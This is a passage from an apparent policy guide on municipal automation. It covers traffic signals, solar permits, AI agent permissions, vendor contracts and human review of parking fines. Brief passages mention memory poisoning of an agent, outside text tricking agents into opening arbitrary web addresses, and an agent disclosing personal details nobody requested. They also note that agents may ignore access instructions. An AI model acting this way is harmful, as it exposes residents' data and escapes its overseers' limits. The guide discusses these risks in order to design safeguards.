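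These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because each city started from different signal timings. Surtrac has the best-documented test, though it was small. Researchers drove the twelve busiest routes through nine junctions in March, before the change, and again in June, after it, mostly making three runs in each of four periods of the day. They had no comparison junctions and did not measure how long pedestrians waited. Four of the twelve routes got worse in each period except midday. According to the US Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013), these were generally routes that the old timing plans had favoured, and no route got worse in all four periods.

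Officials can also use simple arithmetic to help check such claims. Surtrac's 34% rise in average speed implies about 25% less travel time over the same distance, which matches its reported result. *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light*, a case published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports a 15.6% increase in speed and a 32.5% reduction in travel time in the Tongzhou district. On the same roads, that increase in speed would reduce travel time by only about 13.5%, so the two figures must measure different things. The case also reports limits in how the system responds to exceptional conditions.

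Boston's evaluation involved an outside company, but it covered junctions that the city's engineers had chosen to retime. The engineers made far more changes without Google's help, including over 1,000 real-time adjustments in a typical month. Google's Green Light needs no new roadside equipment. It cannot respond by itself to a crash or a burst water main, but an engineer can reject a recommendation that would make pedestrians wait too long.

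Both approaches have spread. When Boston announced the expansion, it had retimed 114 junctions and Green Light was running in 18 cities. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that a pilot began in Vancouver in July 2026 and will run until the end of 2027. Surtrac's inventor licensed it to Rapid Flow Technologies, which has installed it in other cities.

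Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) reported a plan to bring Surtrac's technology to nearly 150 junctions on eight corridors in Pittsburgh. That October, slides by Thompson-Graves (2022), in *City of Pittsburgh*, still listed an adaptive signal system for the project as an upcoming purchase. Iteris' undated inventory entry, *CMU Surtrac Signal System*, lists an existing agreement for the university to operate Surtrac at specific locations in the city.

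### Automatic approval of solar permits

A wrong approval by SolarAPP+, the portal behind Denver's instant permits, could leave unsafe wiring on a homeowner's roof, and the homeowner might never notice without the later inspection.

California had already left officials little to judge in solar permits beyond whether the design met the rules. Existing law required cities to approve solar installations through a building permit or similar nondiscretionary permit, according to the California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee's *Residential solar energy systems* (2022).

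The law that followed, SB 379, requires cities and counties to run an online platform that checks designs and issues permits in real time. According to the text on FindLaw, it covers home solar systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts, with or without a battery, if a licensed contractor applies. That limit is well above the typical home system of about 6 kilowatts. Places with more than 50,000 people had until the end of September 2023 to comply, and smaller ones had another year. The law exempts cities with fewer than 5,000 people, counties with fewer than 150,000, and all cities in those counties.

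A city need not use the platform for designs that SolarAPP+ cannot process. SolarAPP+ excludes ground-mounted panels, apartment buildings and commercial systems, among others, and these go through the ordinary permit process. The software also marks a design as ineligible if its electrical components exceed certain limits, but the contractor can still apply to the city in the usual way.

*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed inspection results. Across eleven places, 35% of SolarAPP+ projects without batteries failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of projects with ordinary permits. Without Phoenix, the rates were 23% and 26%. The researchers did not adjust for differences between installers who use SolarAPP+ and those who don't, so the figures cannot show whether automation affected quality.

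The reasons for failure are more useful. Of the failures with a known cause, 78% involved poor workmanship, which a plan review could not have prevented. Another 17% involved either a checklist missing from the site or an installation that did not match the approved plan. Phoenix still has reason to find out why its SolarAPP+ projects failed more often.

The estimates of staff time saved are less reliable than they look. For 2023, Cook and colleagues calculated a saving of between 9,080 and 21,790 hours by multiplying the number of permits and revisions by 25 to 60 minutes, the range that local officials had given for a manual review. *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026), published by NLR (formerly NREL), estimates a saving of about 18,400 hours for 2024. Installers submitted 37,393 permits that year, and the typical project passed inspection 12 business days sooner than one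 with an ordinary permit. By the end of the year, 264 local authorities had adopted the portal or were piloting it, and NREL had handed management of the portal to the SolarAPP Foundation.

Cook and colleagues counted 215 authorities that had explored the portal but delayed using it, most often because of their existing permit software, payment processing or conflicts with local codes. Authorities that adopted it took a median of 505 days from first contact to a pilot, but only 69 days from the pilot to full adoption. More than 70 adopted it in the last months of 2023, largely because of California's law.

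California now collects annual figures from these cities. The California Energy Commission's *Residential Solar Permit Annual Reporting Table* gives the number of permits and the share issued online but has no column for failed inspections, so a council that wants to know whether its automatic approvals are sound will have to ask its own inspectors.

### Why refusals change the sum

The numbers in this example are invented. A city receives 10,000 permit applications a year, and its software finds that 6,000 meet every rule. An official takes 45 minutes to review an application, and staff time costs $60 an hour.

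If the software approves the 6,000 automatically, it wrongly approves 60. Officials would have wrongly approved 30 of them anyway, so automation adds 30 errors. Inspectors catch 27 of these, and each takes the city 5 hours and costs the owner $1,000 in repairs. The other 3 cause $20,000 of damage each.

The software could not confirm that the remaining 4,000 applications met every rule. Some break a rule, but others contain a typing error, lack a document or describe something unusual but lawful. Officials would approve 1,000 of them after a phone call or a closer look. If the software instead refuses all 4,000 applications, 400 of those 1,000 applicants appeal and win, and each appeal takes 3 hours of staff time. The other 600 give up and lose $2,000 each.

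| | Approving 6,000 automatically | Refusing 4,000 automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | 4,500 hours, worth $270,000 | 3,000 hours, worth $180,000 |
| Additional wrong decisions | 30 | 1,000 |
| Cost of errors to the city | $8,100 | $72,000 |
| Cost of errors to residents | $87,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Overall result | Gain of $174,900 | Loss of $1,092,000 |

The approvals pay off largely because of the inspections. Without inspections, each of the 30 additional errors would cause $20,000 of damage, for a total of $600,000, which is more than twice the value of the staff time saved.

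Automation would save the city $261,900 on approvals and $108,000 on refusals, so a finance department that counts only the city's costs would automate both. The city's saving would be even larger if fewer people appealed. Inspectors do not visit people whose applications the city has refused, and the 600 who gave up do not appear in the city's accounts.

With these costs, automatic refusals would break even at about 140 wrongful refusals among the 4,000 applicants. A city could get closer to that number by automating refusals only when an application clearly breaks a rule, and telling the applicant which rule. It would first have to measure the error rate by having officials review the cases the software would have refused.

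### When only the hard cases are left

One objection to handing over easy cases first is that staff are left with only the hard ones. Their average time per case rises, and a manager who keeps the old targets will think they have slowed down. New staff also lose the simple cases they would have learned from.

A city can prevent much of this by setting new targets and sending some easy cases to staff at random. In the example, a 5% sample would be 300 cases a year and would take 225 of the 4,500 hours saved. Handling these cases would give trainees practice and help the city check the software. The city also has to leave staff enough of the saved time for the difficult cases. Sundsvall reported that its school-transport software had both freed time for other skilled work and reduced staff costs, but a city can't use the same saved hour for both.

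A second objection is that automation expands gradually, until software makes decisions that nobody would have handed over at the start. There is some evidence for this. In the month of the first automated bus card, one of Sundsvall's development managers called the possibilities almost unlimited. Hangzhou's City Brain began with traffic, and by 2020 the city was using it in eleven areas, including health care.

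SolarAPP+ has also expanded its scope. The City of Morgan Hill's *SolarAPP Eligibility Checklist* (2021) allowed only new rooftop systems and excluded panels built into the roof itself. SolarAPP+ has since extended its rules to cover built-in systems and homes that already have panels.

Widening a pilot is reasonable if each new type of case passes the same tests as the first. Installing Surtrac at another junction hands over a type of decision that the city has already examined, though the new street may have more pedestrians. Moving from bus cards to special diets introduces a new type of decision with different risks.

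A shift in the mix of cases is easy to miss when the software stays the same. Projects with batteries made up about a quarter of SolarAPP+ permits in 2023 and almost three-quarters in 2024. Yet the 2023 inspection data included only 156 SolarAPP+ projects with batteries, compared with 3,455 without. The projects with batteries did at least as well as those with ordinary permits, but Cook and colleagues advised caution because the sample was so small. A city whose applications have shifted similarly should examine its own battery inspections before relying on the earlier results.

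## Naming who answers for the system and limiting what it may do

Once a city has chosen a task for software, it has to decide who will answer for mistakes and what the software may do without human approval. Futian, a district of Shenzhen in southern China, gives each of its AI systems a named supervisor, whom officials call a guardian. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has instead told its ministers to adopt AI agents quickly, and Dubai has launched dozens.

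### Futian's guardians

In February 2025 Futian introduced 70 AI "employees" built on R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025) reported that the district also announced what it presented as China's first rules for such systems. The 70 systems cover 240 kinds of task, according to Human Resources Online's *Shenzhen Futian launches its first cohort of 70 DeepSeek-powered AI ‘employees’*. Their tasks include correcting the format of documents, drafting law enforcement papers and sending residents' requests to the right department.

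The rules date from 2024. The district's human resources bureau, 福田区人力资源局, explained the draft in replies to three residents who had commented on it. One worried that a system might get out of control and cause harm. The bureau answered that the systems would operate only within a preset scope, that staff would step in if one behaved abnormally, and that in an emergency a system would stop or switch to a safe mode. Another resident feared that services would get worse. The bureau replied that each department must regularly assess the systems it uses and use the results to decide whether to keep them. Departments must also maintain the software and train staff.

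The guardian guides a system's work and answers for it if something goes wrong. According to Human Resources Online, Gao Zeng, deputy head of the district's data bureau, said that the systems cannot make decisions independently and that each system's supervisor takes full responsibility for its actions. Gao also told China Daily (2025) that AI sometimes gives biased results because of its training data. By his account, the systems support decisions, and the guardian rule does not permit any autonomous action.

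The district reports that the share of residents' requests reaching the right department rose from 70% to 95%. One request in twenty still does not reach the right one. The guardian answers for those too, but may not hear of one until the resident complains.

In March 2026 Futian launched a second version, which runs on a local adaptation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) describes it as capable of "autonomous decision-making", and the developer's chief scientist said it corrects itself and has long-term memory. The 2024 rules still apply, so each department must assign someone to oversee the system and verify its results.

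The new version appears to contradict Gao's assurance, but the one use that China Daily describes in detail is still decision support. At the district's centre for responding to public opinion, the agent plans and carries out an analysis of past work orders, traces the causes of problems and suggests improvements. Officials then decide what to do. Staff used to spend two weeks to a month on such an analysis for each area of public welfare.

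Even so, the guardian's job has become harder, because nobody can check a month's worth of analysis by redoing it. A guardian can trace a few conclusions back to the original work orders, but only if the agent has recorded which orders it used.

OpenClaw also brings security problems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns against using OpenClaw unmodified with sensitive data or leaving it unsupervised for long periods. An attacker could, for example, plant false information in the agent's memory that affects later tasks. Futian's developer says it limited the system to nine core tools to make it easier to control, and that it relies on the government's existing cloud security. A guardian probably cannot judge whether those measures are enough.

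### Responsibility without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the risk to someone in the guardian's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when something goes wrong, even if that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators received much of the blame even though a light on the control panel had led them to think a stuck-open valve was closed.

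Gao's phrase "full responsibility" fits this pattern closely. A guardian in Futian did not choose the model, write the software or decide how many requests it would handle. If the system sends a complaint to the wrong department because of a fault in the model, the guardian is the easiest person to blame, despite being one of the least able to fix the fault.

There is still a reasonable case for guardians. Naming one person counters the problem of many hands that Bovens described, and someone who knows they will have to answer for a system has a reason to object if it isn't ready. The rules also give the department its own duties to assess, maintain and stop the systems, so the guardian is not left to manage them alone.

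A guardian's objection is useful only if the guardian has the power to act on it. In its replies, the bureau describes an emergency stop but does not say whether a guardian may use it. Holding guardians fully responsible also gives them a reason not to report errors, since they would be blamed for them. Careful guardians will recheck everything, and the department will lose much of the time it hoped to save.

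Naming a guardian has probably made it easier for Futian's departments to start using AI, because everyone knows whom to ask. There is no sign that having a guardian has allowed any system to act on its own. The guardian would first need limits that reliably hold when nobody is monitoring the system.

A case study in IMDA's framework describes how the professional services firm PwC divides responsibility among three groups for an agent that drafts internal reports in Singapore. The manager who owns the use answers for whether the agent suits its purpose and whether people oversee it properly. The team that built the agent answers for its design and safeguards, and handles changes to the underlying model. Staff must check a draft before relying on it. A city could divide the work in the same way and still give residents one official to contact. That official would have to find out what went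 wrong and explain it, but would not take the blame for every cause.

### The UAE's targets and Dubai's agents

In April 2026 the UAE's federal government set a goal of moving half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The government will assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the technology and on their speed, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. A month later the cabinet approved a plan that puts a minister or agency head in charge of a team in every federal body. These teams will also develop the measures of success, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*. The government therefore set the target before it had fully decided how to judge whether the agents were beneficial.

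Dubai, one of the seven emirates, has its own government and programme. On 18 November 2026 its crown prince approved the City AI Agent, which is meant to let residents deal with many city bodies in one place. Saseendran (2026) reported in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* that the crown prince also launched 93 agents for human resources, finance and procurement.

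| Programme | Government | Stage in November 2026 | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI in half of government | Federal | In progress, with a deadline in spring 2028 | A target |
| City AI Agent | Dubai | Approved | None in the launch report |
| 93 agents in 85 city entities | Dubai | Launched | Forecasts of 34 million tasks a year, 812,000 working hours saved and costs cut by 151 million dirhams (about $41 million) |

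Dubai's figures are forecasts, not measured results, but they give some idea of what the 93 agents will do. They imply a saving of about 86 seconds per task, which suggests small clerical steps, such as checking an invoice or updating a leave record. The hours saved would equal an average of about five full-time jobs at each of the 85 entities. Each agent would carry out about 1,000 tasks a day on average, too many for a guardian to check one by one.

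Mistakes by these agents are most likely to harm the city's own staff and suppliers. If an agent wrongly rejected a small firm's invoice, for example, the firm might struggle to pay its workers. Saseendran's report names the officials who approved and promoted the programme, but nobody who would answer to that firm. The federal announcement makes ministers accountable for adopting AI, but likewise does not specify who is accountable for the AI's errors.

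A minister assessed on speed has good reason to overlook a system's faults. This is almost the reverse of the incentive in Futian, where a guardian carries all the blame and so has good reason to slow a system down. But the federal plan provides for a phased rollout that depends on continuous assessment of performance and impact. This could correct the imbalance if the assessments count mistakes and complaints as well as the number of services converted.

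A mandate from the top can make departments share data and redesign their procedures, which a guardian cannot do. An agent that works across 85 entities needs that authority behind it. It also needs someone to decide, for each entity, what it may open, change and spend.

### Setting an agent's permissions

IMDA's framework goes into the most detail on how to set these limits. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records that the Singapore government launched it in January 2026 with the message that humans are ultimately accountable. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Most of the framework's case studies describe companies' own practices, so they are better evidence that a practice is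 feasible than that it works.

The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026) offers American state and local governments guidance on oversight, security, transparency and accountability. Agencies that pay cash assistance to families can use it to work out where human review remains essential. Levinson (2026), in *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*, describes it as helping governments prepare for AI agents and keep their use responsible afterwards.

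Suppose a city wants an agent to deal with broken heating in city-owned flats. The agent will read a tenant's report, look up the flat, book a contractor and tell the tenant when to expect a visit.

The city starts by giving the agent its own account. If the agent used a housing officer's login, the records would show that officer ordering every repair the agent ordered, and the agent could open every file that the officer can. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The account should also show whether the agent was acting independently or on behalf of a particular member of staff. IMDA also recommends a central list of agents, which lets the city find and close accounts left over from old pilots.

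The next step is to decide what the account can open and change. The heating agent needs tenants' addresses, their phone numbers and the repairs calendar, and should be able to change only the calendar. It does not need rent arrears or medical notes. Under the framework, an agent gets only the access its task requires, for a limited time, and cannot pass that access on. The person who authorises the agent should not be able to give it more access than they have.

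These limits work best when the city builds them into its databases, because an agent cannot reveal information it never had. If the city only instructs the agent not to open medical notes, the agent might ignore the instruction, or text in an outside message might trick it into doing something else. Google and several Singapore government agencies ran into both kinds of problem when they tested agents that operate a web browser as a person would. One agent filled in applications for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the testers had given it but the application did not call for. In another test, an agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses after being told to.

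The city then lists the actions that need a person's approval. IMDA suggests including high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. The heating agent could book a standard visit by itself but would need approval to replace a boiler or cancel another tenant's appointment. The framework also counts messages as irreversible, but staff would save little time if they had to approve every text. The city could approve the wording once and let the agent fill in only the date and time.

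Dayos, a company that sells AI automation software, sorted its own IT help desk requests this way. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. For another 30%, it finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

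The scoring is sensible, but a city should be wary of copying the results. Dayos classed access requests as something the agent can handle alone, reasoning that staff can reverse them. But by the time a housing department withdraws someone's access to a tenant's file, that person may already have read it.

IMDA also advises that an agent refuse to act if it can't reach an approver or if no rule covers the action. This is a good default for payments, but it is less suitable when a tenant has no heating in January, because waiting can also do harm. Such a case should go straight to the emergency repairs line.

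Caps on spending and volume limit the damage from errors that the approval list misses. If the city allows the agent to spend up to $300 on a visit, a faulty agent could still spend $180,000 by booking 600 duplicate visits overnight. A limit of 40 visits a day would keep the loss to $12,000. The city might also cap the spending on each flat, because an agent could get around the $300 limit by splitting a $900 job into three visits.

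Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, sets caps of this kind for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may pay out in total. Separate hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The director can fairly answer for these limits because he or she approved them in advance, whereas a Futian guardian cannot fairly answer for a model that somebody else chose.

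Finally, the city needs logs to reconstruct what the agent did. If a tenant complains of waiting nine days for a repair, the responsible official should be able to find the original report, how the agent classified it, which calendar entries it checked, what it booked and who approved any step. The log should also show which model version and settings were in use at the time. Nobody, including the agent, should be able to delete log entries.

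Some agents also write out their reasoning, but IMDA cautions that this may not be a faithful explanation of what they did, so the official should rely mainly on the record of actions. Agents produce far more log entries than anyone can read, so the framework recommends automatic alerts for events such as repeated failures or a blocked attempt to open a file. For the heating agent, a useful alert would flag a second booking for the same flat within a few days.

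Before the agent goes live, staff should try to make it break each limit. To test a Singapore property company's agents, the engineering firm Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about information those accounts were not supposed to see. A city could do the same with a junior employee's login.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, also widened access in stages. In October 2025 it gave AI coding agents only to its own employees, for non-critical systems, and blocked the agents from connecting to outside tools. During this phase it set up central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved tools. The second phase extends the agents to developers in other agencies and later to contractors. GovTech found that constant approval requests were wearing people out, so it let agents run some commands without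 approval inside a sealed-off environment.

The city needs a different approach for agents that belong to somebody else, because it cannot set all their permissions. Vendors often add these agents to software the city already uses, such as a permit system. The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts such agents to their own vendor's product by default. A city could do the same, allowing the permit agent to work on permits but not to enter the benefits system. If the agent needs something from another department, the city can route its requests through a gateway that records them and filters out sensitive data.

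### Dividing responsibility with vendors

A city that buys an agent depends on its vendor for much of this, including the logs. After San José introduced an AI policy in early 2023, some vendors would not tell the city what data they had used for training or how accurate their systems were, Leila Doty explained in the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025). Other governments had the same problem, and that November San José founded the GovAI Coalition to set a common standard. The coalition had more than 150 member agencies when the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described it, and more than 850 by August 2025, according to the GovAI Coalition (2025).

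The GovAI Coalition publishes templates that any public agency can adapt. In its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, the vendor lists each function of the system, its intended field of use, its training data, and all configuration options and default settings. The defaults are especially important for an agent, because it may come with wider permissions than the city wants. The coalition's Vendor Agreement is a legal addendum for contracts that involve AI, and its Incident Response Plan covers what the agency does when a system fails.

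Vendors fill in the FactSheet themselves and have an interest in making their products look good. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied the FactSheet in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) because there was little evidence of how people produce and use such documents. A city can test the answers during the pilot. It can also attach the FactSheet to the contract, so that a false answer becomes a breach.

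The Federation of American Scientists wants state governments to go further and refuse to award or renew an AI contract unless the vendor has supplied a fact sheet. It also recommends standard clauses on responsible AI and closer review of riskier purchases, and argues that contract terms can bring benefits without new legislation. Because some government AI contracts last a decade or more, the pilot is a good time to negotiate, before the city depends on the product.

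Audit rights let the city check what the vendor has told it. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions* add a review of training data to the state's usual right to examine a contractor's records. Such a review may help explain why a system scores some applicants lower than others. For the heating agent, a right to see the log of every action would be more useful to the city, in a form its own staff or an outside auditor can read without the vendor's help.

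A contract clause that requires incident reports has to define an incident. The General Services Administration, the US federal purchasing agency, drafted a clause that would make contractors report incidents within 72 hours and then send daily updates, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft takes its definition from federal information security law, so it would probably not cover an agent that sent a thousand complaints to the wrong department without a security breach. A city should add wrong decisions, actions outside the agent's permissions and unexpected changes in its behaviour to the definition. The city also needs its own alerts, whatever the contract requires, because an agent that can make hundreds of bookings in a night could make many mistakes in 72 hours.

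The federal draft would also require contractors to summarise the steps between a system's input and its output. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected that the clause assumes a contractor owns and operates the underlying model, when most only use one or build it into a larger system. It said these contractors generally cannot guarantee that the model is neutral or compel that much disclosure, and can be responsible only for what they control.

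This is a fair point about the inside of the model, and it applies Elish's argument to companies. It is much less convincing for the agent's actions, because the company that connects a model to a city's repairs calendar can record what it sent to the model, what came back and what the agent then did, without help from the model's developer. The same principle suggests how to divide liability, as in these possible failures of the heating agent.

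| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What the city needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors go to the wrong flats because the city's address list is out of date | The housing department | A named owner for the list |
| After a model update, the agent misreads "no heating" as a minor fault | The vendor | Notice of updates, and time to test them |
| The agent books hundreds of duplicate visits overnight | Whoever set its limits | A daily cap, and a record of who chose it |
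| A supervisor approves a visit to the wrong address | The supervisor, if the request showed the right one | A record of what the supervisor saw |

The tenant should not have to work out which row applies, because the city remains answerable to its residents in every case. The contract determines only how much the city can recover from the vendor afterwards.

That amount may be small, because vendors commonly limit their liability, for instance to a year's fees. If the heating agent costs $80,000 a year and its 600 duplicate visits cost $180,000, the city loses at least $100,000 even if the vendor accepts all the blame. With the cap of 40 visits a day, the loss would be $12,000, well below the vendor's $80,000 limit.

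Asking for unlimited liability is unlikely to solve this. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that no contract can remove every risk. A small city with one modest pilot has little bargaining power, but it can use the coalition's templates and read contracts other members have shared. If a vendor still refuses to provide logs or separate identities for its agents, IMDA suggests choosing another product or narrowing the task. The heating agent could then draft bookings for a housing officer to make, without having access to the calendar.

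## Writing escalation rules and testing human review

Even an agent with tight permissions will encounter cases it should not finish alone, so it needs an escalation rule that specifies which cases it must hand to a person. Gothenburg's robot follows such rules when it leaves some safety alarms to a social worker. The rule helps the resident only if the person receiving the case has the time and information to notice a mistake. Cities can measure whether reviewers have both, but few seem to have tried.

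### What a complete rule contains

Most escalation rules rely on one of six triggers. The examples below are for invented software that renews a monthly payment towards rent.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The software is less than 95% sure that it has found the right tax record | Errors about which the software is confident |
| Missing data | The employer's wage figure has not arrived | Figures that arrived but are out of date |
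| Adverse outcome | The calculation would cut or end the payment | Payments that were too low from the start |
| Vulnerable person | Staff have marked the household for personal handling | Anyone whose situation the city does not know about |
| Unusual case | The rent has doubled since last month | A fault that affects every case in the same way |
| Request by the resident | The applicant asks for a caseworker | People who do not know that they can ask |

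A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the software is right. The software should be right in about 95% of the cases it scores at 95%. A city can check this by having officials decide a few hundred past cases at each confidence level and comparing their decisions with the software's. Even an accurate score covers only the question that the software answers. For example, a high score for reading a number plate does not show whether the driver was lawfully unloading a wheelchair.

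The escalation trigger for vulnerable people depends on information that a city may not have, or may not want to share across its systems. The rent software needs only an instruction to send a tenant's case to staff, not the tenant's medical notes.

A complete rule also states who receives the case, the deadline for acting, and what happens if nobody does. For the rent software, it might read: "If the calculation would cut a payment by more than $50, the duty caseworker decides within two working days. After that, the case goes to the team manager, and the household receives last month's amount until someone decides."

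It is easy to leave out what happens when nobody reviews a case in time, and then whoever wrote the software has in effect chosen the outcome. As with the heating agent, the right default depends on the harm that waiting would do. If nobody reviews a proposed parking fine in time, the city can drop it and lose less than €100, but holding back a rent payment may put the tenant in arrears. If the city pays last month's amount instead, the household may have to repay some of it, so the letter should warn them.

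The person who receives the case must also be able to change the outcome. Washington State's law on facial recognition requires reviewers to have "the authority to alter the decision under review", according to ECGI, a European research institute on corporate governance. Reviewers of parking fines usually have that authority but still let many mistakes through.

### Dutch parking fines

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked nine municipalities how their staff check the fines that scan cars propose. In four, reviewers work entirely from photographs. In three, a reviewer who is unsure sends a colleague to look at the car, and in two an officer always goes. The study's annex, however, lists five as fully remote and four as sending someone in unclear cases.

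Sending a colleague when in doubt is an escalation rule, but it works only if the reviewer has a reason to doubt. Employers set no time limit, yet the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 reported that reviewers judge dozens of images a minute. Even 20 a minute would leave three seconds for each. The screen often shows the colour and model of the registered car, which can expose a misread plate. It may also show the driver's earlier fines, which could make a reviewer suspicious of someone who was fined repeatedly by mistake.

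More time would not solve every problem. A photograph taken from a passing car may not show that the driver is loading goods or waiting for a passenger. Disabled drivers put a paper card behind the windscreen. The card belongs to the person, so a search by number plate does not normally find it. If the photograph does not show the card, even a careful reviewer will approve the fine.

The authority estimates that drivers lodge 500,000 to 750,000 objections a year and win 300,000 to 450,000 of them. These totals are rough because it extrapolated them from the municipalities it surveyed. Successful objections alone overturn about 10% of fines, so the authority puts the true error rate above that. It had too little data to compare this with the error rate of officers who patrol on foot.

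Municipalities can overlook the problem because they often judge the system by how accurately it reads plates, or by its errors as a share of all scans. About 13 in 1,000 scans lead to a fine. Suppose 2 of those 13 fines are wrong, and one driver contests successfully while the other simply pays. The error rate is then 0.2% of scans but 15% of fines. The authority recommends using the second figure, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The number of wrong fines that drivers simply pay is assumed here, and a city can estimate it only by investigating a sample of uncontested fines.

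A reviewer who sees one photograph at a time is also unlikely to notice a series of mistakes. One driver told the municipality about a new number plate, but the municipality did not store the change properly. The driver received a wheel clamp and nine mistaken fines in a short time. Each fine would have looked correct to a reviewer, because the records showed no right to park.

Some municipalities have limits that interrupt such a series of fines, which the authority calls circuit breakers. One large city stops after three fines in two weeks and looks into the case. Another municipality alerts a member of staff from the third fine, who then follows a set procedure. These two rules are close to complete escalation rules, since the case reaches a person who has to act on it. A third municipality allows at most one fine a day, which limits the damage but doesn't alert anyone to the case. Three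 of the nine municipalities had no automatic limit, and one of these relied on drivers to get in touch.

A limit can also be too loose. The authority points out that a maximum of five fines a day would still allow fifteen in less than three days. At the 2024 maximum charge of €78.80, those would total €1,182, before any unpaid parking tax. Some parking contractors also run a second check at night, without taking up reviewers' time, in case a payment was missing only because a computer system was down.

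In June 2026 the Dutch interior minister, Pieter Heerma, answered a member of parliament's questions about the fines in *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* (Heerma, 2026). He said that municipalities cancel a wrong fine and refund any payment after a successful objection or appeal. Asked whether so many errors called for compulsory human checks, he replied that the surveyed municipalities already had them and that such checks did not rule out errors. He left it to each municipality to reduce the number of errors. A driver who pays a wrong fine without objecting is therefore unlikely to get a refund unless the municipality finds the mistake itself.

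### New York's bus cameras

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts cameras on its buses to catch vehicles that block bus lanes. Hayden AI's software identifies possible violations, and someone at the city's transportation department is supposed to watch the video before the city issues a ticket. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reported that the system had produced more than 530,000 violations since 2019. The MTA credits the cameras with making buses 5% faster on routes with cameras and says those buses have 20% fewer collisions.

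The city wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on the M79 and Bx35 bus routes. More than 870 were parked legally in spaces that interrupt the M79's bus lane, because nobody had programmed the cameras to exclude those spaces. The other 3,000 or so tickets went to drivers during what should have been a 60-day warning period without fines. An MTA spokesman told Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, that this period is normally used to find and fix such glitches. That safeguard also failed, because the software had the wrong timing for the warnings.

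Reviewers could have caught the first mistake. The photograph on Johnatan Cuji's ticket, for example, showed the car in a legal space. Reviewers were much less likely to catch the second, because the video would have shown a vehicle blocking a bus lane, as the software reported. To reject the ticket, a reviewer would have had to know when fines began on that route. Checking the ticket's date against a list of each route's start date would have been more reliable than adding reviewers.

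The transportation department would not explain to either news organisation why its reviewers missed the legally parked cars, or tell NBC how many reviewers it has. It said that all its automated cameras, including those for speeding and red lights, produce more than 40,000 violations a day and that a person reviews each one. If a review takes 30 seconds, that is 333 hours of work a day, or about 42 people working eight hours without a break.

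The MTA said it had corrected the software, had cancelled or was cancelling all 3,800 tickets, and was refunding any payments. But one driver, George Han, received about a dozen tickets and had little success contesting them in court. The letters of apology came only after a local television station took up the story. Hayden AI told Rose that the errors came from a configuration issue and had nothing to do with the AI. That may be true of the part that recognises vehicles, but a city has to test the whole system, including its maps and dates.

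### Experiments on human review

In more controlled conditions, researchers have tested how people respond to advice from software. Many expect to find automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and stop looking for errors.

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Participants who were told that an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who were told that a human expert had. The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this. It also found that people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

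The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but it did not find the selective pattern either. The researchers suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits. If so, that alertness might fade over time.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fairer. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination.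 The fairer AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

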